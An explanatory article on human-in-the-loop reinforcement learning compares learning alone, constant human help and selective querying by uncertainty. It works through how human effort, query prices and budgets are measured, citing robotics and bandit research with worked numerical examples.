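# Reinforcement learning that asks a human only when uncertain: human effort, data cost and accuracy

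## Learning alone, with constant help, and with help on request

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. The method has produced strong players of board games and video games as well as controllers for robots, usually after a very large amount of practice. A person who can do the task, or at least tell a good attempt from a bad one, can shorten that practice, but people are expensive and they tire. The system's builder can leave the agent to learn alone, keep a human on hand the whole time, or have the agent ask for help only at certain moments, usually when a measure of its own uncertainty is high. These options differ in how much practice and how much human work the agent needs to reach a given accuracy.

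### The basic terms

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) built a simple simulation of a robot arm learning to pick up a cube. At each step, the agent observes the state *s* of its environment, which here is only the cube's position on the table. It then picks an action *a*, here a target position for the gripper. The environment moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*, which is +1 when the gripper grasps the cube. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

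The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the episode *T*, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a grasp ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now and a grasp a hundred steps away about 0.37, so discounting favors policies that grasp sooner.

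Many methods also learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and carries on from there. As Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, explain, an agent with an accurate Q-function can simply take the action with the highest value. While the estimates are still poor it must also explore, for instance by taking a random action 5% of the time, as their agents did. In a small problem Q is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action; larger problems need an approximation such as a neural network. The standard method for the table, Q-learning, corrects one entry after every step:

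Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the highest estimated value in the next state.

### Why learning alone takes so long

Suppose the table starts at zero and only a grasp earns a reward. Until the first grasp, every reward and Q-value is zero, so the bracket is zero, the table never changes, and the arm moves at random. If a grasp takes one exact sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each step, random movement will find it about once in a million attempts. At ten seconds each, a million attempts would take a physical arm about four months of continuous running. The first grasp then corrects only the entry for the last move, and the arm has to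 return to where it made that move before any value passes to the move before it. Some algorithms spread credit back along the whole path at once, which helps after the first grasp but doesn't make it happen sooner.

Even a small test environment can pose a serious exploration problem, according to Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*. Their agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid and earns +1 for reaching a goal tile and nothing for anything else. The episode ends if the agent falls into a pit or reaches the fiftieth step, and each move has a one-in-ten chance of going astray at random. Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the number of steps needed to learn an acceptable policy as one of the major obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning.

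Designers can reduce the problem without human help by rewarding partial progress, which is called reward shaping. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H's arm, for example, also earns reward for getting closer to the cube. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a shaped reward more easily reinforces behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. With a badly chosen bonus, an arm could earn more reward by hovering beside the cube than by lifting it.

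### What a human can supply

A human can help in four ways, and they ask for different skills.

The simplest form of help is a reward: the person watches the arm and presses a key for good or bad. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two well-known methods that interpret this score differently. TAMER treats it as an estimate of the best achievable Q-value for that action, while COACH treats it as a judgement relative to the arm's current policy, so the same action can earn praise when the arm is a beginner and none when it is an expert.

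The human can instead advise an action, such as "move left". The arm follows the advice, observes the result and updates Q as it would after any other step. Torrey and Taylor compare advice to particularly lucky exploration. The teacher and agent need to share only the set of possible actions. Torrey and Taylor start the Q-values low because, if they start high, the agent keeps trying new actions and is slow to repeat the advised one.

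In a takeover, the human controls the arm for a while, perhaps by remote control, and the agent learns from the recorded states and actions. Some systems learn only by copying. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) combines copying with reinforcement learning. The human controls a whole episode, and the agent imitates each recorded action unless its Q-function gives that action a clearly lower value than the agent's own choice. This gives the agent some room to improve on the human's performance.

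The last kind is a preference comparison, in which the person watches two clips of the arm and says which is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many answers to predict a score for any behaviour, and the agent then trains on those scores. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced the idea independently in 2011. A major advantage is that the person doesn't need to be able to operate the arm. But each answer only picks the better of two clips, so it guides the arm less directly than an advised action, which specifies what to do.

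Advice on which action to take speeds up learning on a task that already has a reward, whereas preference comparisons usually define the reward, and without them the agent has nothing to learn from. Studies of preference comparisons therefore often have no meaningful "learning alone" condition and must compare selective questioning with random or exhaustive questioning.

### Three regimes

The three regimes differ in when the agent sends a query, a single request to the human. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H express this as a second policy, which outputs 1 when the arm asks and 0 when it does not. The output is always 0 under pure reinforcement learning and always 1 under constant help. Selective querying covers everything in between, provided a rule decides when to ask, and often has a query budget, a cap on the total number of requests.

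The cube-picking arm trained for 50,000 steps under each regime, and the experiment added a fourth condition in which the arm asked for help at random. A program acted as the teacher.

| When the arm asks | Final success rate | Queries per successful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Never (pure reinforcement learning) | 61% | 0 |
| At every step (constant help) | 100% | 1.33 |
| At random steps | 100% | 0.63 |
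| When progress stalls or reverses (selective querying) | 100% | 0.66 |

Selective querying halved the number of questions without reducing success, but asking at random did the same with slightly fewer questions. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simple task, in which many moments are about equally good for asking. The table supports their explanation, since an arm that asks at every step and needs 1.33 queries per grasp must be finishing in one or two steps. They tested a single simulated task and left a study across several random seeds to future work. Their rule also responds to a lack of progress, not to uncertainty. The experiment is useful because it sets out the comparison clearly and shows that asking fewer questions than constant help is easy to achieve. It provides little evidence about whether uncertainty is a good basis for choosing when to ask.

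### Who decides when help comes

Help is human-gated when the person decides to step in and agent-gated (usually "robot-gated" in robotics papers) when the agent decides to ask. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes both procedures. In the human-gated one, the person sees the state and the agent's intended action at every step, and either allows the action or takes control. In the agent-gated one, the agent applies two tests. While it is in control, it uses the first to decide whether to hand over to the human, without knowing what the human would do. During the takeover, it uses the second to compare its own proposed action with the human's, and it takes back control once the two are close enough.

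Human-gated training counts as constant help here, however rare the interventions, because the person may touch the controls only a few times in an hour but has to watch for the whole hour. Agent gating removes the need to watch, but *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023), a paper on robot navigation, points out that somebody then has to define the criterion for asking.

That criterion relies on worse information than the human has. Cai and colleagues show this with two drives in a car simulator, which they chose to motivate their own method. In one, the car ahead swerves and the human wants to step in, but the agent's uncertainty estimate doesn't trigger a request for help. In the other, the estimate triggers a request on a curve that the agent is already taking correctly. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of this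 information gap in the video game Pac-Man, with a trained program as the teacher. The best rule overall left the decision to the teacher, which corrected mistakes in important states. After 200 training episodes, its students averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best rule, but it required far more of the teacher's attention than the other rules. Among those other rules, whether the teacher or the student took the initiative made no statistically significant difference to the score. Amir and colleagues then split the decision, so that the student asks for attention and the teacher judges whether advice is worth giving.

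### Two kinds of uncertainty

When an agent asks for help because it is uncertain, the kind of uncertainty matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Suppose the cube lies in a corner of the table where the arm has made only two attempts. The arm has too little data to predict whether its usual grip will work there, but more attempts, or one human demonstration, would resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or in the answers. Suppose the cube is slippery and a good grip fails one time in five. After ten thousand attempts, the arm can estimate that rate very precisely but still can't predict whether the next attempt will succeed.

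If an arm's true success rate is 0.8, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.18 after 5 attempts and about 0.018 after 500. This uncertainty is epistemic, so it shrinks with data. More data doesn't reduce the randomness of a single attempt, whose result has a standard deviation of 0.4 whether the arm has seen 5 attempts or 500. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) makes the same point with an unfamiliar coin, whose bias becomes clear after a thousand flips even though the next flip is still just as random.

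A human answer is data, so it can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, and only the first is a reason to ask. An agent that doesn't distinguish between them will keep asking about the slippery cube until its budget runs out. A person might still take over a risky grasp to protect the equipment, but the agent may learn nothing from it. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that learning algorithms usually do not separate the two, and that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a system has to give a prediction. The source is relevant when an agent can ask a human instead.

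*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that this boundary holds only within a given model of the situation, since even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who fully knows the coin's physical state. Likewise, a pressure sensor in the gripper might reveal which grips are about to slip. The arm could then learn to predict slips that had looked like chance, and perhaps it would be worth asking a human about them.

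### The first ask-for-help rule

The idea of asking when uncertain is about thirty years old. It goes back to Jeffery Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). As Rigter and colleagues describe the rule, the agent runs ordinary tabular Q-learning, and when all the actions in a state have similar Q-values it asks the human which one to take. Amir and colleagues write it as a threshold on the difference between the highest and lowest value:

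ask if max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < threshold

Suppose the arm can move in four directions, with values 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, and the threshold is 0.05. The highest and lowest values differ by only 0.03, so the arm asks a human. In another state the values range from 0.10 to 0.70, so it acts by itself.

The rule takes almost no computation, and early in training it works roughly as intended, because an untouched table is full of equal values. But a small difference can mean either that the arm has no data or that it has plenty of data showing that the choice makes no difference, as when two paths to the cube are equally short. In the second case the question is a waste, and the arm will ask it again on every visit. The arm can also fail to ask when it needs help, because a few lucky attempts can open a wide gap between values that are not yet reliable. The rule therefore detects near-ties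 in the table, which only partly overlap with epistemic uncertainty.

Torrey and Taylor used the same quantity in the opposite way. In their teacher-student setting, a trained program can advise a learner only a fixed number of times. They computed the difference using the teacher's finished Q-function, where a large value means that a wrong move loses a lot of reward, and had the teacher give advice when the difference was large. In Pac-Man the limit was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps of a single well-played game. That was enough to speed up learning noticeably in several of their tests. For one type of student, advice given immediately at the start had no significant effect, but the same amount reserved for mistakes in important states did.

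The fixed budget became a standard feature of later experiments, but constant monitoring by the teacher was harder to retain. Ilhan and colleagues call it impractical because communication and the teacher's attention are limited, and they note that the teacher cannot see inside the student's model. In work with neural networks, the student often decides when to ask, as in Clouse's scheme, but uses signals other than the Q-value difference. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that because advice is scarce, it should go to the states where the agent is uncertain about the best action.

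## Counting what human help costs

Comparing learning alone, constant help and selective querying requires three measurements from each training run: the number of steps the agent took in its environment, the amount of human work, and the agent's final accuracy. Steps are easy to count and accuracy is fairly easy to test. Human work is harder to measure because researchers count it in at least half a dozen ways, and the choice can change which of two methods appears to need less of it.

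### Steps and accuracy

Many robots act at a fixed rate, so steps convert directly into time. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) trained every method in a simulator for three hours at ten steps a second, or 108,000 steps. It tested the policy from about every fifth minute of training in 100 attempts without human help. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. If the true rate is 90%, an estimate from 100 attempts has a standard error of three percentage points, so a gap of one or two points is little evidence of a real difference between methods. For tasks with a graded score, the average return replaces the success rate.

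The robot has to be tested without human help. The same paper also plots success during training, but a person takes over in some of those episodes, so such a curve can rise because the person is rescuing the robot.

### Units of human effort

The simplest measure is the number of queries. It works well for advice on single actions, where each answer takes about the same time, but it can't be relied on when the questions differ. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists time per query and mental load as alternatives. It also notes that good-or-bad ratings are quick to give but contain little information, so the agent needs more of them. A method that asks more questions may therefore take less of the person's time.

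Takeovers need other measures, because one request can lead to two seconds of human control or two minutes. *I3L* (2026), a paper on robots that move around and handle objects, defines three. Let h_t be 1 if the human is in control at step *t* and 0 otherwise, in an episode of *T* steps at *f* steps per second:

number of takeovers = number of steps where h_t = 1 and the previous h was 0

intervention rate = (sum of h_t) / T

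takeover time in seconds = (sum of h_t) / f

An intervention rate of 20% in a one-minute episode means twelve seconds of human control, which could be one takeover or ten. The rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a robot has one episode of 100 steps, half of them under human control, and then one of 900 steps that it completes alone. The average of the two episodes' rates is 25%, but the human controlled only 5% of all steps. *I3L* averages over episodes in one analysis and pools the steps in another, so readers have to check which figure a paper gives.

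The intervention rate also depends on the operator's instructions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports episode length, intervention rate and success rate side by side. One operator trained the robot with all four methods, under written instructions to control the first three to five episodes completely, then let the robot explore after a severe error, and give another full demonstration after five failures in a row. A laboratory with a different procedure would get a different rate from the same algorithm.

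Minutes of work and workload ratings capture more of a person's effort than a count of demonstrations does. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator recorded two sets of demonstrations in virtual reality during a 60-minute session. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the researchers rejected any that touched a wall or missed the set's criterion, so the number of accepted demonstrations understates the work. The operator also rated the effort and mental demand, but ratings from one person in one session can't show how tiring the method is in general.

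Time spent watching is the measure that papers most easily leave out. The construction study measures human effort as takeover steps converted into minutes. If the help is human-gated, the person has to watch throughout to decide when to step in, so the actual effort is the full three hours.

### The cost of switching

A takeover costs more than the time at the controls. The person has to stop other work, reach the robot and understand its situation, and afterwards return to what they were doing. Each change of control is a context switch. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine these costs into one figure, the burden per episode:

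B = C · (L + I)

Human help takes *C* · (*L* + *I*) units of time, where *C* is the number of switches from robot to human, *L* is the delay that each one causes, including the switch back, and *I* is the average number of human actions per takeover. One unit is the time of one action. If *L* is 15, twenty human actions take 10 · (15 + 2) = 170 units when spread over ten takeovers, and 2 · (15 + 10) = 50 units when spread over two.

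An earlier paper by the same group, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, shows how the delay can decide a comparison. It counts switches in both directions, so the burden is *L* times the number of switches plus the number of human actions. A robot smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric, with a person available to take over. Under an older method, SafeDAgger, the robot took back control early. Under LazyDAgger, it waited until its own proposed action was close to the human's. The totals for ten trials of each were:

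| | Successes | Context switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

SafeDAgger needed fewer human actions than LazyDAgger. With switching included, the burdens are 53*L* + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21*L* + 43 for LazyDAgger, where *L* is the time one switch takes divided by the time one action takes. LazyDAgger is less of a burden whenever *L* is above 9/32, or about 0.28, which will nearly always be true of a person. In simulation, the break-even point was 1.5 for fabric smoothing, and 0, 4.3 and 7.6 for three walking and running tasks. Someone already at the controls might have an *L* below the higher values, but someone in another room would not, so a builder has to measure *L* where the system will run.

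The formula leaves out the work of watching a robot and of recovering it after a failure. *IIFL* (2023) includes some of the recovery work by treating a physical reset, such as standing a fallen delivery robot upright, as one of the actions a human can take. That paper concerns fleets, in which a few people help many robots. It uses a measure from *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) called return on human effort, which is the fleet's average performance divided by the human effort it required. In a simulation of 100 robots, the best allocation of people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives.

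Ratios like this are convenient, but they can make a weak agent look good simply because it asks little. The cube-picking arm that never asked had the best ratio, zero queries per grasp, but the lowest success rate. Reports should therefore give the success rate alongside the ratio.

### An estimate of the labour of watching

The best-known early estimate of what constant oversight costs comes from Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. In their experiments, a person watched every frame of an Atari game, slowed down for the purpose, and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the watching. The person therefore had to stay until the classifier had seen enough catastrophes:

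human time = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, so the human time was a little over four hours. The resulting classifier blocked every catastrophe in that game.

The estimate grows quickly when catastrophes are rare. After about 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided it that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A more competent agent can therefore take more human time to oversee, because the person waits longer for each useful example. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge, a much harder game in which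 the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge, would take at least a year of human time, because agents of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the ledges.

These figures are extrapolated from 2017 agents and a design in which a human judges every frame. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) applied the same reasoning to simpler tasks, where judging a step took about 0.1 seconds, and reported three to five hours of oversight. It kept the total down partly by sometimes starting the agent next to the obstacle, which makes catastrophes more common and ρ smaller. Saunders and colleagues also proposed letting the human rest until the agent approaches an unfamiliar or dangerous region, but they add that the rule for calling the human back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Missing some good questions is acceptable when an agent asks only to learn faster.

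### A price or a budget

Once effort has a unit, the builder can include it in the agent's objective in two ways. One charges a price *c* for each of the *N* queries, and the other limits their number to a budget *B* (a separate quantity from the burden above):

maximise expected return − c · N

maximise expected return, subject to N ≤ B

The unit penalized can vary. *UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each step of human intervention in robot training. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) involves no human and penalizes the agent for measuring the state of its environment. It calls rewards minus these penalties the costed return.

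The two objectives are closely related. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that decides when a cheap language model should consult a stronger one. The controller maximises task success minus a fixed penalty per consultation, and the same objective applies when the adviser is a person. The paper describes this as a Lagrangian relaxation of maximising success under a budget, with the penalty replacing the hard limit. Suppose a policy is the best one at penalty *c* and uses 500 queries on average. Any policy with a higher return and an average of 500 queries or fewer would also score higher after the penalty was subtracted, so no such policy can exist. The original policy is therefore also the best one for a budget of 500 queries on average.

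Some query budgets may not correspond to any price, because the best policy can jump from many queries to few as the price rises. Even without a true jump, the number of queries can be very sensitive to the price, so a claim that a method "rarely asks" is hard to interpret without knowing the price. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studied a system that makes a series of predictions and can pay to consult an expert on each. With settings chosen separately for each fee, the paper's method consulted the expert in 79.4% of rounds at a fee of 0.51 and in 9.7% at a fee of 0.85. Over the full range of fees, from 0.17 to 8.52, the share fell from 96% to 0.1%.

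The cube-picking experiment used both objectives, and neither had much effect on the comparison. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H subtracted 0.05 from the return for each query. After this penalty, always asking had the highest return, 198.4, followed by random asking at 196.6, selective querying at 192.4 and no help at 91.1. Selective querying saved about two-thirds of a query per grasp, which reduced the penalty by only 0.03. The cap did not constrain querying either. The reported shares imply a limit of about five queries per attempt, and always asking used only 27% of it.

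A budget is easier to set than a penalty for each request, because the builder usually knows how many hours of help are available. A penalty lets the agent weigh each request against its expected benefit, but someone has to express a minute of human time in units of reward. Discounting can also distort that comparison. The penalty applies immediately and the benefit often arrives at the end of the task, so discounting shrinks the benefit relative to the penalty and favours asking later. Sowietzki and colleagues turned discounting off for this reason.

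### A price that depends on the last question

A fixed price treats the second question in ten seconds like the first question in an hour. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a price that is highest immediately after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum:

price = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · Δt / T_q while Δt < T_q, and C_min after that

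Here, Δt is the time since the last question, and T_q is the time the price takes to reach its minimum. The robot helps a person cook without knowing which dish the person has in mind. It measures its uncertainty as the entropy of its beliefs about the dish, which is 0 when it is sure and log *n* when *n* dishes are equally likely. It asks a question when the entropy exceeds the price times log *n*.

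A robot might give one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, so its entropy is 68% of the maximum. If the penalty for asking starts at 0.9 after each question and falls steadily to 0.3 over ten steps, it is 0.72 after three steps, and the robot doesn't ask. After four steps it is 0.66, which is below 0.68, so the robot asks. The rule compares the penalty with the robot's uncertainty rather than with the value of information, which is the expected gain in reward from having the answer.

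In 967 simulated cooking sessions averaging about 23 steps, the robot asked 1.94 questions per session. Asking questions raised the share of steps at which its top guess was right from 57.5% to 75% or more. The simulated cook could not get annoyed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the falling penalty for asking matches how people experience interruptions. The robot was inferring a goal rather than learning a task by reinforcement, but the same penalty could be added to any rule for deciding when to ask.

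### Pricing failures as well as help

An agent that never asks for help can still create work for people, who have to deal with its failures. Rigter and colleagues count both demonstrations and failures as human effort. In their main experiments, a human demonstration of a whole episode counts as 1 unit and a failed episode counts as 5, which represents the time needed to recover the robot. The aim is to minimise the total over all episodes.

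Before each episode, the robot estimates its probability of success, p, from the results of earlier episodes that passed through similar states. It also calculates the standard deviation of that estimate, σ. Only its 50 most recent episodes count, because its policy keeps changing. It then compares two costs:

cost of acting alone = (1 − p − α·σ) · 5

cost of asking the human = 1

The method assumes that the human always succeeds, so the human's cost is exactly 1. The robot therefore acts alone when p + α·σ is at least 0.8, where α sets how optimistic the robot is about an uncertain estimate.

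This reverses the usual rule of asking when uncertain. Suppose α is 1 and p is 0.65. If σ is 0.20, the sum p + ασ is 0.85 and the robot tries by itself. If more experience reduces σ to 0.05, the sum falls to 0.70 and the robot asks. The robot tries when it is unsure because the attempt will show how good it is, and it asks once it has good evidence that it would fail. In the experiments, a larger α led to fewer requests.

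Rigter and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, an arm pushing a block along a table and a wheeled robot driving through a gap, with 15 runs of each condition. They compared it with reinforcement learning alone and with a schedule that collects all the demonstrations at the start. They did not test a human controlling every episode, so the cost included here for that case is calculated from their unit costs. The last two rows show the setting with the lowest cost out of three.

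| Total cost (demonstrations) | Block pushing, 1,200 episodes | Navigation, 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4,947 (0) | 1,811 (0) |
| Human in every episode (calculated) | 1,200 (1,200) | 400 (400) |
| All demonstrations first | 934 (400) | 349 (130) |
| Robot chooses when to ask | 758 (220) | 358 (144) |

In the block-pushing task, learning without human help had by far the highest cost because the arm failed about 990 times out of 1,200. Choosing when to ask clearly lowered the cost. In navigation, it cost only about 10% less than constant human control and did slightly worse than the best fixed schedule. With the most optimistic setting, it cost 438, more than constant human control. Rigter and colleagues think the navigation task was simple enough to learn from demonstrations alone, which favours collecting them early.

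As expected, the robot asked for more demonstrations in block pushing when the penalty for failure was higher. It asked for 281, 332 and 421 demonstrations at penalties of 3, 5 and 7. Rigter and colleagues also ran block pushing with a limit of 120 demonstrations. The robot on a fixed schedule did better at first because it received all its demonstrations at the start, but the robot that chose when to ask reached a high success rate sooner, probably because its demonstrations came from starting positions it had not yet mastered.

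They then ran each method once on a physical robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. Each method used 142 demonstrations in 400 episodes. The total cost was 442 when the robot chose when to ask and 517 with the fixed schedule, corresponding to 60 and 75 failures. A human driving every time would have cost 400, less than either method. Either method could still end up with a lower total cost than the human if the robot kept working and failed in fewer than one episode in five, because its cost per episode would then be below the human's. Whether selective querying saves effort can therefore depend on how long the system is used.

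### A worked comparison of the three regimes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose all three regimes reach the same final accuracy. Learning alone takes 200,000 steps. Constant help takes 50,000 steps, with a query at each. Selective querying takes 60,000 steps and 3,000 queries. Let a step cost 1 and a query cost *k*:

learning alone: 200,000

constant help: 50,000 + 50,000k

selective querying: 60,000 + 3,000k

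If one query counts as *k* steps, selective querying has a lower total than constant help when *k* is above 10,000/47,000, or about 0.21, because it takes 10,000 more steps but saves 47,000 queries. It has a lower total than learning alone when *k* is below 140,000/3,000, or about 47, because it saves 140,000 steps but adds 3,000 queries. Between those values, it has the lowest total of the three methods.

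| Cost of a query, in steps | Learning alone | Constant help | Selective querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 55,000 | 60,300 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 550,000 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 5,050,000 | 360,000 |

The range is wide, but real systems can easily fall outside it. Suppose an answer takes five seconds and an hour of the person's time costs as much as an hour of the machine's. If one step is a ten-second grasp attempt, *k* is 0.5 and selective querying is cheapest. If the robot takes ten steps a second, *k* is 50 and learning alone is slightly cheaper. In a simulator that runs a thousand steps a second, *k* is 5,000, and human help is worth paying for only if the agent can't reach the required accuracy without it.

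The example also assumes that each query takes the same human effort under constant help and selective querying. A person who is already watching may answer in a second, while a person called away from other work first has to switch tasks. Selective querying still takes less total effort as long as each of its queries takes less than about 13 times the effort of a query under constant help.

When the regimes differ in final accuracy, total cost isn't enough to rank them. Sowietzki and colleagues compare the share of the accuracy gap a method closes with the share of the extra cost it uses. On a set of software-repair tasks, the cheap model alone solved 18% for $11.48 and the strong model alone solved 62% for $45.90. Selective consultation solved 48% for $22.09, so it closed 68% of the gap for 31% of the extra cost. Assigning tasks to the two models at random would be expected to close only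 31% of the gap for the same money. The same calculation works for human help, with learning alone and constant help as the endpoints, provided that constant help is more accurate.

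## Deciding whether a question is worth its price

Once each query has a price *c*, the agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer, called the value of information, is greater than *c*. This value depends on how uncertain the agent is, whether the answer could change what it does, and how many times it would benefit from the change.

Suppose a robot arm has 100 grasps left and can use either of two grips. Grip A is known to work half the time. Grip B is new, with an estimated 40% chance of working 80% of the time and a 60% chance of working only 10% of the time. B's expected total is 38 successes, so without help the arm uses A, for an expected total of 50. If a human can tell it which kind of grip B is, the arm will use B when B is good and A when it isn't, which raises the expected total to 0.4 · 80 + 0.6 · 50 = 62. The answer is worth 12 successes on average. With five grasps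 left, the uncertainty about B would be the same, but the answer would be worth only 0.6 of a success.

### Paying to see the reward

Much of the theory concerns an agent that pays for feedback on its own actions. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first appeared at a workshop in 2016), the agent chooses at each step whether to pay a cost *c* to see its reward. It receives the reward either way, but an agent that never pays cannot learn, because it never finds out how well it is doing. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000.

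The simplest version is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states. The agent has *K* actions, known as arms, each with a fixed average reward, and picks one in each of *n* rounds. Its regret is what it loses compared with an agent that plays the best arm from the start and never asks:

regret = expected sum over all rounds of (μ* − R_t + c · Q_t)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round *t*, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward in that round and 0 otherwise. If the best arm yields 0.7 on average, an agent that spends 100 rounds on an arm yielding 0.5, and pays 2 each time to see the reward, adds 100 · (0.2 + 2) = 220 to its regret.

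In the worst case, regret grows faster with *n* when observations have a price. Suppose two arms differ by a small gap Δ. The agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better, and if it never finds out, it can lose Δ in every round, or nΔ in total. In an ordinary bandit, an observation costs at most Δ, the loss from trying the worse arm, so finding out costs about Δ · 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. With a price, each observation costs at least *c* however close the arms are, so finding out costs about c/Δ². The hardest gap is the one at which finding out costs as much as not finding out:

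ordinary bandit: 1/Δ = nΔ, so Δ = n^(−1/2) and the loss is about n^(1/2)

paid observations: c/Δ² = nΔ, so Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and the loss is about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3)

With 10,000 rounds and a price of 1 per observation, and ignoring constants, the loss is about 100 in the ordinary bandit and 464 with paid observations. The hardest gap is about 0.046, and the agent needs about 464 observations to resolve it, so it pays in fewer than 5% of rounds. Paying in every round would cost 10,000. If the price rises to 10, the loss with paid observations roughly doubles to 1,000 and the number of observations falls to 100.

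No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) cites a lower bound proportional to c^(1/3) · n^(2/3), which Tucker and colleagues proved in 2023 for an agent that pays to see the reward of the arm it has just played. The paper itself studies a harder problem. Before each round, the agent sees *d* numbers describing the situation, such as the website user who will receive a recommendation. The expected reward of each arm is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the agent can buy feedback on any arm. If the weights can change arbitrarily over time, regret is at most about (cKd)^(1/3) · n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If they stay fixed and the best arm leads by at least Δ in every situation, regret grows only logarithmically with *n*, and its main term is cKd · log n / Δ². The same algorithm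 achieves both rates, and the case doesn't have to be specified in advance. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gave an earlier algorithm of this kind for the plain bandit.

The logarithmic rate improves on the worst-case rate only after many rounds. With a price of 1, two arms, five numbers and a gap of 0.2, its main term is about 2,300 after 10,000 rounds, while the worst-case figure is about 1,000. After a million rounds, the main term is about 3,500 and the worst-case figure is about 21,500. These figures again leave out constants. The analysis also requires the agent to know exactly how often each situation occurs, which few real systems do.

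### Ask first, then stop

In a bandit with fixed average rewards and a known number of rounds, the best plan is to ask in every round up to some point and then never again. Krueger and colleagues argue that if the agent doesn't ask in this round, it enters the next one with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so a question that wasn't worth *c* before is now worth even less. If the averages drift, old answers go out of date and the agent has to keep asking.

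Finding the exact moment to stop asking is impractical because the agent would have to plan for every possible record of successes and failures. With K arms and n rounds, the number of records grows as n^(2K), which is about 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

Schulze and Evans explain why the usual exploration methods don't help either. A Q-learning agent treats "act and ask" and "act without asking" as two actions. The first always has a value exactly *c* lower, so the agent learns never to ask. Optimism and Thompson sampling, two popular methods, have the agent guess the rewards and act as if the guess were true, so it has no reason to ask about them.

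Calculating the value of only the next question also fails. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 6 of 10 observed rounds and arm B in 4 of 10. One more success would raise B's rate to 5 in 11, and one more failure would lower A's to 6 in 11, so no single answer can change the agent's choice. The agent therefore calculates that one question is worth zero and stops asking, even though ten more answers might well show that B is better.

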